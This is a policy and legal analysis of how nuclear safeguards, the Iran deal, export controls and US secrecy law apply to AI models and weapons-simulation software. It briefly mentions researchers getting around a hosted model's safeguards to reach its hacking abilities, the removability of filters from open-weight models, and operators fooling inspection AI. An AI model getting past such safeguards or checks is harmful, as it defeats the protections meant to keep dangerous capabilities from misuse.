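That reasoning works only if the IAEA knows where the material is, and in Iran it does not. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not told the agency what has happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, since the United States and Israel bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025. Evidence of design work becomes much more important when a state may already have completed the hardest step, obtaining the material.

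### Can inspectors investigate without nuclear material?

Lawyers have long argued about whether the IAEA may look for nuclear material that a state has not declared. In an exchange published in *IAEA Legal Standards*, Daniel Joyner argues that the agency may only verify the state's declaration, and Christopher Ford replies that the state's safeguards agreement covers "all" nuclear material, including hidden material. The IAEA agrees with Ford and cites decisions by its 35-country Board of Governors. Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013) objects that the Board's decisions cannot settle what the agreement means. In practice, the IAEA's view has prevailed since the early 1990s. It is also the more sensible view, because otherwise a government could avoid inspection by leaving material off its declaration.

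The IAEA's authority is less clear when weapons work involves no nuclear material. ElBaradei said in 2005 that the agency did not have "an all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization". The following year he told the Board that the agency's legal authority was limited without "some nexus to nuclear material".

*Handling Iran's Weaponization File* (Hibbs and Persbo, 2014) reports that experts disagree on whether the Additional Protocol extends to weapons work. Some would leave investigations of weapons work to the five nuclear-weapon states on non-proliferation grounds, presumably because inspectors from other countries could learn weapon secrets. Others argue that weapons work shows an intention to use nuclear material in explosives, and so gives the IAEA reason to ask whether the state has declared all its material.

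This last argument is strong, but it justifies asking questions more than forcing access. If a state refuses access, the IAEA's head can call for a special inspection, which may need the Board's approval. The Congressional Research Service says the IAEA does not need a link to nuclear material to request access, but the Board is more likely to approve if the link is close. A university computing centre that has never held uranium would be a difficult case. If the state still refused, the Board could report it to the UN Security Council.

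The IAEA has asked about computer studies before. In 2014, Iran agreed to provide information about modelling allegedly connected to weapons. In 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating weapons-related work before the end of 2003. But Iran cooperated while it was negotiating for relief from sanctions, so this is weak evidence of what the IAEA could get from a state with less to gain.

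### The ban on computer models in the Iran deal

The 2015 deal between Iran and six major powers, known as the JCPOA, went further than the NPT. In Section T, Iran promised not to engage in four activities that could contribute to developing a nuclear explosive device. *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists the first as "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". The other three concerned explosives, measuring equipment and neutron sources.

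Iran could ask a commission of the deal's members to approve non-nuclear uses of some of the equipment, but not of computer models. Section T also had no end date, although many other limits in the deal were due to expire after 10 or 15 years.

The ban would have covered a surrogate model trained to imitate a weapon simulation, because it applied to any computer model meant to simulate a nuclear weapon. Copying such a program from abroad would have counted as "acquiring" it. Using a general chatbot would probably have been legal, because a chatbot is not a model of a nuclear device, but having it write a weapon simulation would arguably have counted as "developing" one.

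Section T did not mention the IAEA or explain how anyone would check compliance with it. In September 2017, Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, said "our tools are limited", Business Recorder reported. He explained that Iran had agreed to submit declarations or allow access in other parts of the deal, but he saw no such commitment in Section T. Russia argued that the agency had no authority over the section, but Western governments and the IAEA disagreed.

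Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, argues that the agency had enough authority. The agency reportedly believed that the Additional Protocol would cover 90 to 95 per cent of the work, and another part of the deal let it request access to any site. Blanc also opposes a detailed list of forbidden equipment, because Iran could then have used anything just below the limits. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* similarly concludes that the criticisms have some merit but are exaggerated.

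Blanc is persuasive about the legal authority, because the deal's access rules explicitly covered "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA". If Iran and the IAEA could not agree within 14 days, the commission had seven more days to advise on a solution, and Iran then had three days to carry it out. Five of the commission's eight members could decide, so Iran, Russia and China could not have blocked access by themselves.

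But the right to enter a building is less useful for finding software than for finding nuclear material. Inspectors have found uranium particles at undeclared Iranian sites years after the suspected activity, even though Iran had tried to clean some of the sites. In 24 days, a programmer could easily move a simulation to another computer and wipe the first. The 90 to 95 per cent figure is the agency's estimate of how much of the job it had the authority to do, not of its chance of finding hidden software.

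### Accusations, and the end of the deal

In 2024, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, said Iran had likely broken the ban. In *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) surveyed several hundred Iranian scientific papers and examined 157 of them in detail. They argue that Iran used civilian and conventional military research as cover for modelling relevant to nuclear weapons.

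The papers show that Iran had relevant skills, but they are weaker evidence of a violation. The institute chose the 157 papers because they discussed technology related to weapons, so the number does not show how unusual such work is. Section T banned models of nuclear explosive devices, but many of the materials and processes in the papers also have other uses. A code that calculates how a metal behaves under pressure could serve a weapons programme or an ordinary engineering project. To tell which, investigators would need to know who ordered the work and what else those people were doing.

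The dispute over Section T is now mostly historical. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began exceeding its limits the following year, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in August 2025, but Iran, Russia and China dispute the validity of that step. The Congressional Research Service describes the deal as "effectively no longer in force".

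Ordinary inspections have nearly stopped too, because the IAEA halted almost all its work in Iran after the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. Murphy reports that in the quarter before the Board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, the agency's head says a current agreement between Washington and Tehran requires access, but Iran insists that key sites will stay closed until there is a final deal. It is unclear whether a final deal would include anything like Section T.

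### What other agreements add

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans only nuclear explosions, so it leaves simulation legal. *Making Nuclear Weapons* (2017), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes a similar loophole for subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. PAX expects this loophole to matter more to states improving an arsenal than to those building a first weapon. The same is probably true of simulation, which is more useful to a state with data from past tests. The treaty has not entered into force because it still needs ratification by several states, including the United States and China.

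The **2017 ban treaty** comes closest to a general prohibition. Its members promise never to "develop" nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on developing, producing, manufacturing, or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons* interprets this to include computer modelling of warheads. This is a monitoring group's interpretation rather than a court ruling, but it fits the ordinary meaning of "develop". The treaty also forbids helping "anyone" to do what it prohibits, so it covers help to private groups as well as states. However, none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The treaty also relies on existing IAEA safeguards, so it gives inspectors no new right to examine software.

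**Resolution 1540**, which the Security Council adopted in 2004, covers private groups and binds every UN member. Governments must make it illegal for such groups to try to develop or acquire nuclear weapons, and for anyone to help them. A person who knowingly used an AI model to help terrorists design a bomb should therefore be breaking national law almost anywhere, provided the government has passed the required laws. Governments must also control related technology, including weapon-design technology, if it is on a national control list or falls under an international agreement. Whether this includes a particular AI model depends on what those lists cover. A UN committee reviews governments' reports on what they have done, but it has no inspectors.

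### AI in the inspectors' own work

The IAEA has also been developing machine learning for its own inspections. Its cameras photograph places such as spent-fuel ponds at regular intervals, and inspectors later check the images for undeclared movements. Older review software marks any change in a chosen part of the picture, including a shadow or a passing worker. A trained model can recognise the containers that carry fuel and mark only the images where one appears or moves.

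Screening images with a model could save inspectors a lot of time. A camera that takes a picture every five minutes produces about 26,000 images in 90 days. At ten seconds an image, an inspector would need 72 hours to check them all. If a model flagged 1 per cent of them, the inspector could check those in about 43 minutes. But the inspector would miss any container that the model failed to recognise, and an operator who knew the model's weaknesses could disguise one.

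Models can also compare satellite images of the same site and mark new buildings, digging or unusual traffic for an analyst to examine. Satellite images matter most when inspectors cannot enter. In September 2025, the IAEA used commercial images to report that the June attacks had significantly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants. The images could not show where the enriched uranium had gone, and satellite images would be even less useful for finding weapons-design software.

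The Federation of American Scientists lists support for verification among the lower-risk uses of AI that governments should prioritise. A false alarm in verification normally leads to a question or a visit, and people have time to check it. But it can still damage relations if it leads the IAEA to make a mistaken accusation.

The agency also has to explain its suspicions to the state concerned. Under the Iran deal, it had to give the reasons for an access request in writing and provide relevant information. Iran has often rejected the agency's evidence. In 2024, for example, Iran said that the agency's assessments relied on "unauthentic documents" from Israel. A model's estimate that a site was 87 per cent likely to be suspicious would be even easier to dismiss, because neither Iran nor the Board could check the reasoning. A tool that identified six dated photographs of a container leaving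 a building would give both evidence to examine. The inspectors could present the photographs without revealing how the tool works, since that information might help an operator fool it.

Language models could also search for signs of weapons modelling in far more scientific papers than the institute's survey of Iran covered. This could give the IAEA leads on computing that no state has to declare. Many leads would be false because much of the relevant science has civilian uses. The agency would still need the state's cooperation or a link to nuclear material before it could press hard for access to follow up on the rest.

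## Do export controls and secrecy laws cover software and AI models?

Export controls cover some nuclear software and technical information, but the international lists they are based on do not appear to name AI models or weapons-design codes. A general model that anyone can download mostly falls outside the controls, while a model trained on unpublished reactor data could well need a licence. US secrecy law may go further, because its category of Restricted Data can include weapon-design information that someone worked out from public sources. No court appears to have applied that category to an AI model.

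### The two supplier lists

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) grew out of meetings that began in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device and showed that countries could misuse peaceful nuclear technology. It now has 48 member governments, including the United States, Russia and China. According to the group's account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the NSG's guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through national law. Members must agree unanimously on any change.

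The trigger list, part of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), covers nuclear material and equipment made especially for nuclear work, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Exporting these items triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. The dual-use list, an annex to the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), covers things with ordinary industrial uses that could also make a major contribution to a weapon, such as precise machine tools and high-speed cameras.

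Both lists also cover some software and technology connected with the listed items. The guidelines define software as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and a program as a sequence of instructions for a computer. They define technology as "specific information required" to develop, produce or use a listed item. It can be data, such as blueprints, formulae and "models", or assistance, such as training and consulting.

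An AI model does not clearly fit either definition. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are not a sequence of instructions, and a computer needs a separate program to run them. They might count as technology, because that definition lists "models" among its examples. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the same word has been in the US definition of technology since at least 1996, when nobody writing export rules had today's AI in mind.

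In a 2026 analysis, SIPRI researcher Kolja Brockmann explains that the word "required" also limits the control to information needed to reach the performance that puts an item on the list. A model trained only to improve one type of enrichment centrifuge would probably meet this test, but a general model that can explain how motors work rarely would, because it is useful for thousands of machines.

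The controls do not apply to basic scientific research or to anything "in the public domain", which the guidelines define as available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The dual-use list also exempts software that anyone can buy in shops and install without much help. An open-weight model that people may freely copy and pass on fits the public-domain definition, but a hosted model doesn't, because the company keeps the weights private even if anyone can use the chatbot. Some open-weight models are harder to classify, because a licence that forbids users to pass the model on might cancel the exemption, although copyright alone does not.

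### What the lists leave out

The contents pages of the 2023 dual-use list have no entry for AI or for codes that simulate nuclear weapons. The chapter on components for nuclear explosive devices lists "None" under "software". The only software listed in the chapter on test equipment for weapons development is for improving the performance of certain cameras.

The IAEA published updated versions of both lists in April 2026. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) describes only one change from the 2025 meeting, which concerns turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand. The group's account of its annual meetings from 2023 to 2025 doesn't mention AI.

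A catch-all clause that the group adopted in 2004 fills part of this gap. Under it, governments should require a licence for unlisted items that "are or may be intended" for a nuclear explosive activity. The guidelines define that activity to include research, development and design, so the definition covers computer work that the NPT's undefined word "manufacture" might not. Ordinary engineering software could therefore need a licence if the buyer wanted it for a weapons programme.

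The catch-all clause depends on someone knowing or suspecting what the buyer intends. A supplier of a large machine deals with a named customer and ships to an address, which gives officials something to investigate. The publisher of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has downloaded it. Governments also apply the clause according to their own licensing practices, so the same sale could need a licence in one country but not in another.

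Software and technical information are also easy to send unnoticed, because an engineer can share a file or explain a process on a video call without anything passing through customs. Export lawyers call these intangible transfers. Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) governments endorsed revised advice on controlling them at their July 2025 meeting in Cape Town. The NSG's *Good Practices* describes the advice as practical measures for limiting unlicensed transfers of sensitive technology. The advice helps governments and companies apply existing controls but does not add AI models to the control lists.

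### Which US agency controls what

The United States divides control of nuclear exports among several agencies. The NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that the NRC licenses nuclear equipment and material, while the Department of Energy controls unclassified nuclear technology and assistance under a regulation called Part 810. The Commerce Department controls dual-use items.

Part 810 is the most relevant of these rules for reactor software. It covers technology and services for developing, producing or using the main parts of a reactor, including the equipment that controls its power, according to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*. Public information is exempt. In April 2026, the Energy Secretary added Thailand to the list of destinations where companies may send certain technology without advance approval, bringing the total to 51 (Department of Energy,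 2026). Companies must still report these exports, and they need specific authorisation for other destinations.

Part 810 covers assistance, so it can apply even when no document or program is transferred. An American engineer who helps a foreign company design a reactor core may need authorisation for the advice alone. If the engineer's employer supplied a specialised AI model instead, the requirement would probably still apply. But the rule was last fully rewritten in 2015, and it is unclear how the Department of Energy would treat a general chatbot that gave similar advice without its supplier's knowledge.

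The **Commerce Department's nuclear end-use rule** is the main American version of the catch-all. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that an item will directly or indirectly help to develop, produce or use nuclear explosives. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, "knowledge" includes awareness of a "high probability" of such use, and exporters cannot protect themselves by deliberately avoiding the facts. For example, if a customer asks a company to adapt an unlisted simulation program and mentions a warhead in its emails, the company can't claim ignorance by pointing to an order form marked "materials research".

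This rule generally does not apply to published software, because publication takes software outside the Commerce Department's regulations. A separate provision restricts Americans from knowingly supporting work on nuclear explosives in most countries, even if they export no listed items.

The State Department's **munitions list** covers military items, and its nuclear category includes tools that simulate the conditions created by a nuclear explosion or its effects on equipment, buildings and people. A surrogate model that did the same job would probably count, because the category describes what a tool does, not how it works. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* lists three questions lawyers must answer about military AI: whether the model itself is a defence article, whether its code or training data are controlled technical data, and whether helping to train it is a defence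 service. The munitions list matters less for weapon design itself, which is mainly governed by the secrecy rules in the Atomic Energy Act.

### The short-lived control on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first US export control on model weights. Timewell, a Japanese consultancy, reports that the rule created a control number, 4E091, for the most advanced models, defined as those trained with about 10²⁶ or more computing operations. The rule did not cover models whose weights were already public.

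The threshold measured computing power, not nuclear ability. A small model trained on confidential reactor data would have fallen far below it, while a large model that knew little about nuclear engineering could have exceeded it. So even if the Trump administration had kept the rule, it would have been a poor way to find the models most useful to a weapons programme.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the department rescinded the rule, while Mayer Brown, writing in June 2026, describes a policy of not enforcing it. The difference could matter because a government can change an enforcement policy more easily than issue a new rule. For now, companies can treat the control as inactive.

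### Is using a model from abroad an export?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably screen users by nationality. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted some trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos.

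The dispute was about cybersecurity, not nuclear weapons. According to public reports cited by Mayer Brown, researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to their hacking abilities. But the letter's legal theory could apply equally to a model with nuclear abilities, because it treats both the model and remote access to it as subject to export control.

That departed from earlier practice. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The bill suggests that its supporters doubted the department already had this power, though they may only have wanted to remove the uncertainty.

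The *Harvard Law Review* essay sets out the arguments on whether access to a model counts as an export. US rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". But a chatbot user sees an answer, not the weights or source code. In 2016 the department said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. The deemed export rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

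The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers to a great many questions. A good enough copy gives that person part of what the original model's weights contain. This is a fair concern about a rival laboratory that sends millions of queries, but it is a weak reason to treat one person's question as a transfer of the whole model.

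The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a different argument, which treats the model's answer, rather than the model, as the controlled item. If an answer contained unpublished information required to build a listed item, the company would have released that information to the user. The letter to Anthropic did not rely on this argument, but for nuclear technology it is more convincing than the letter's theory, because it fits the ordinary definition of technology and would not restrict harmless conversations. It would be hard to apply, since a company can't request a licence for an answer that doesn't exist yet.

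On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. It is unclear how the case ended. Anthropic released newer versions of both models in November and made Fable generally available, so the letter did not lead to a lasting ban on foreign access to the company's most advanced models.

### How European practice differs

The European Union combines the NSG's lists with those of other supplier groups in one binding list, and national authorities issue the licences. Under EU law, making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU counts as an export, so a company can break the rules without sending a file to a particular customer.

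The EU list can go further than the NSG's. The University of Liège (2025) reports that the 2025 update included controls that EU members supported but the international groups could not unanimously agree on. The EU could therefore add an entry for nuclear AI software without Russia's or China's consent, although exporters outside the EU would not have to follow it.

Under the EU's catch-all rule, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if officials say it may be for nuclear weapons. An exporter who knows of such a purpose must tell the authorities. Member states can also require authorisation when an exporter only has grounds to suspect it. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) shows that Italy, Austria and Sweden have done this, while Germany, France and the Netherlands have not. An Italian software company could therefore need authorisation because a customer's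 questions looked suspicious, while a French company would not.

SIPRI suggests deciding whether a model needs a licence by looking at how it was made. Basic learning algorithms are usually too general to control, but the choice and labelling of training data can show what the developer intended. If a company spent months collecting measurements from one type of reactor, its model was probably meant for that type. This approach is sensible for specialised models and gives officials records to examine. It is less useful for general models, which may learn a subject because it happened to be in their training text.

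Brockmann doesn't think export controls can cover every widely useful model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. He calls instead for governments to publish how they interpret terms such as "required" and "specially designed". He finds the existing guidance clearer on nuclear weapons than on conventional arms, because governments already agree that they should refuse licences for exports meant for nuclear weapons. The harder problems are recognising such an export and proving that it happened, which may require investigators to examine a company's computers.

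### Information that is secret from birth

The US Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of weapons material and the use of such material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out with no access to government files. Most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

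According to Princeton CITP, disclosing the data carries criminal penalties only if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law.

In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had drawn on public sources and interviews with scientists and government employees. The government's lawyers conceded that much of the information was public but argued that presenting certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. In March the judge, Robert Warren, issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped publication until the courts could decide the case fully.

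In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine printed Morland's article in November. Warren's order shows that one judge was willing to enforce the law against an article based largely on public sources, but it doesn't bind other courts, and no higher court decided whether the law was constitutional. Wikipedia's *Born secret* article, reproduced on a personal site, says the Department of Energy itself has called the doctrine controversial.

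### Could a model's answer be Restricted Data?

According to Princeton CITP, there is a high chance that a court would treat some answers this way. The government's concern in 1979 was the combining of scattered facts, which language models do well. Unlike export controls, the Act has no general exception for conclusions drawn from public sources.

That prediction seems too confident. It rests largely on a temporary order from a case that the government abandoned. Read literally, the law could also make a student's correct calculation secret, and a court might look for a narrower reading to avoid that result. The outcome would probably depend on the answer:

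- An answer that repeats declassified facts is not Restricted Data.
- An answer that combines public facts into a weapon-design insight the government still keeps secret would raise the question left open in 1979.
- An answer from a model trained on actual Restricted Data would be the clearest violation, because the secret came from the government.

A company would have trouble telling the first two apart without help from officials who know which facts are still secret. CITP therefore wants the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test their models before release. Otherwise, a developer might not learn that its model had crossed a legal line until officials sent a subpoena.

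### Who would be liable?

A model can't be prosecuted, so a court would have to decide which person or company communicated the information. Export law raises a similar question about who the exporter is when a model generates controlled information. An article on Just Security calls that question "deceptively simple". Possible exporters include the company that trained the model, a business that adapted it, the operator of the computer it runs on, and the user who asked the question.

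The user often has the weakest defence. A person who spends weeks extracting weapon-design information and then sends it to a foreign government has shown intent. The company that trained the model usually has no such intent, but "reason to believe" is a lower standard. CITP notes that Judge Warren inferred reason to believe largely from the danger of the information, and suggests that a court could likewise infer it from AI companies' public warnings about nuclear risks.

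If courts accepted that argument, they would penalise the companies that are most open about what their models can do. A company that had tested its model and blocked dangerous answers could reasonably reply that its warnings led it to take precautions, which would put it in a stronger position than a company that had seen the same warnings and done nothing.

CITP also distinguishes between hosted and open-weight models. A company can filter the answers of a model it hosts, as Anthropic does with the classifier it developed with NNSA, so perhaps only an answer that got past the filter would be secret. Anyone can remove the filters from an open-weight model. If people could retrieve weapon secrets from its weights, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data, and the developer could not recall the copies. No court appears to have considered this theory. A judge would also have to decide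 how easily people must be able to retrieve the secrets, because a model that gave a correct answer once in a million attempts, among many wrong ones, would be a poor source of them.

### The free-speech objections

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the US government to block publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Judge Warren decided that an article on the hydrogen bomb met a test of this kind. A similar claim about a chatbot's answer would be open to challenge, because a reader would still need nuclear material, equipment and skilled people to endanger anyone.

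Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers the algorithms behind an AI model and the text that people use it to write, but not the model's weights. They rely partly on a case from the 1990s in which Daniel Bernstein challenged US export controls on his encryption program. The courts treated human-readable source code as a form of expression but did not extend that protection to object code, and the case ended without a binding precedent. Weights resemble object code in that people can't read them, though a developer could reply that publishing them lets other researchers study and discuss the model.

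Mark and Scher expect courts to be more willing to accept a licensing system for releasing models, with clear standards and a way to appeal, than a law that makes research secret. An unexplained letter to one company has fewer of these safeguards. Even the licensing system would probably need a new act of Congress. The *Harvard Law Review* essay also notes that Congress has protected "informational materials" from some sanctions, and the customer who sued over the Anthropic letter argues that this protection covers a model's answers.

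Secrecy can work when a discovery is new and few people know it. Mark and Scher recount that in February 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard withheld a paper relevant to building graphite reactors. German scientists made faulty measurements and wrongly rejected graphite, which slowed their programme. AI models present the opposite case because they learn from information that is already widely available. CITP therefore asks whether governments should concentrate on later steps towards a weapon instead of on information.

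### Four test cases

The table applies these rules to four invented cases, each involving an American company with no other licence or exemption.

| Case | Rules that probably apply | Rules that probably don't | Where lawyers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general model whose weights anyone can download and share | None of the export rules | NSG lists, Part 810 and Commerce's end-use rule, because the model is public | Whether the weights could be Restricted Data |
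| The same model fine-tuned on unpublished reactor codes and sold to a foreign power company | Part 810 | Restricted Data, if the reactor information is unclassified | Whether the weights contain the controlled technology or only general skill |
| A controlled reactor-physics code that an AI agent runs for a foreign customer | Part 810, for the code and probably for the service | Exemption for public information | Who the exporter is, and whether the results are controlled if the code stays in the United States |
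| A foreign user's question to a hosted general model | Limits on supporting weapons work, if the company knows the purpose | The inactive control on weights, which stay on the company's computers | Whether access is an export, and whether the answer could be controlled technology or Restricted Data |

**The fine-tuned model.** The company might argue that nobody can read the reactor codes in the weights. Investigators could test that claim by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. They could run the original codes on 100 new problems, give both versions of the model the same problems, and count how often each came close to the codes' results. If the general model did so on five problems and the fine-tuned one on 95, it would be hard to deny that the codes had given the fine-tuned model a controlled ability. If both did so on about 90, the unpublished codes would have added little.

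The company might instead publish the fine-tuned weights and claim the public-domain exemption. The NSG's definition covers information that someone "has" made available, but doesn't settle whether exporters can qualify by publishing the information themselves. The Department of Energy would have good reason to reject the claim, because publication would make previously unpublished reactor technology available to every country. The claim would be much stronger if the company had used only public reactor codes.

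The controls on a physics code still apply when an AI agent, rather than an engineer, runs it. If the agent copied the code to a server abroad, that would normally be an export. Blaming the agent might not protect the company, since US export law allows civil penalties for unintentional violations. The rules are less clear if the code stays in the United States and the customer receives only a table of results. Older Commerce Department opinions suggest that using the code remotely is not an export of the code. But the results could themselves be controlled technology, and running the calculations could count as assistance under Part 810.

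A code that simulated nuclear weapons would fall under different rules. If it modelled the effects of an explosion, it could be on the munitions list. If it contained weapon-design information, it would probably be Restricted Data, which the company could not lawfully give to the customer at all.

Nuclear export law does not cover most questions that users abroad ask a hosted model, because the answers contain public information. The legal position changes if the company learns that a customer is working on a foreign nuclear weapon, for example when a reviewer reads a flagged conversation. If the company then kept the account open, it could be knowingly supporting that work, regardless of what the courts decide about access.

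Under Commerce's rule, an exporter that deliberately avoids the facts counts as knowing them, so a company that switched off a filter after it produced alarming results could not easily claim ignorance. The rule is less clear about a company that never built a filter. Such a company has not ignored any particular warning, and no export rule described here clearly requires it to monitor its users for signs of nuclear weapons work.
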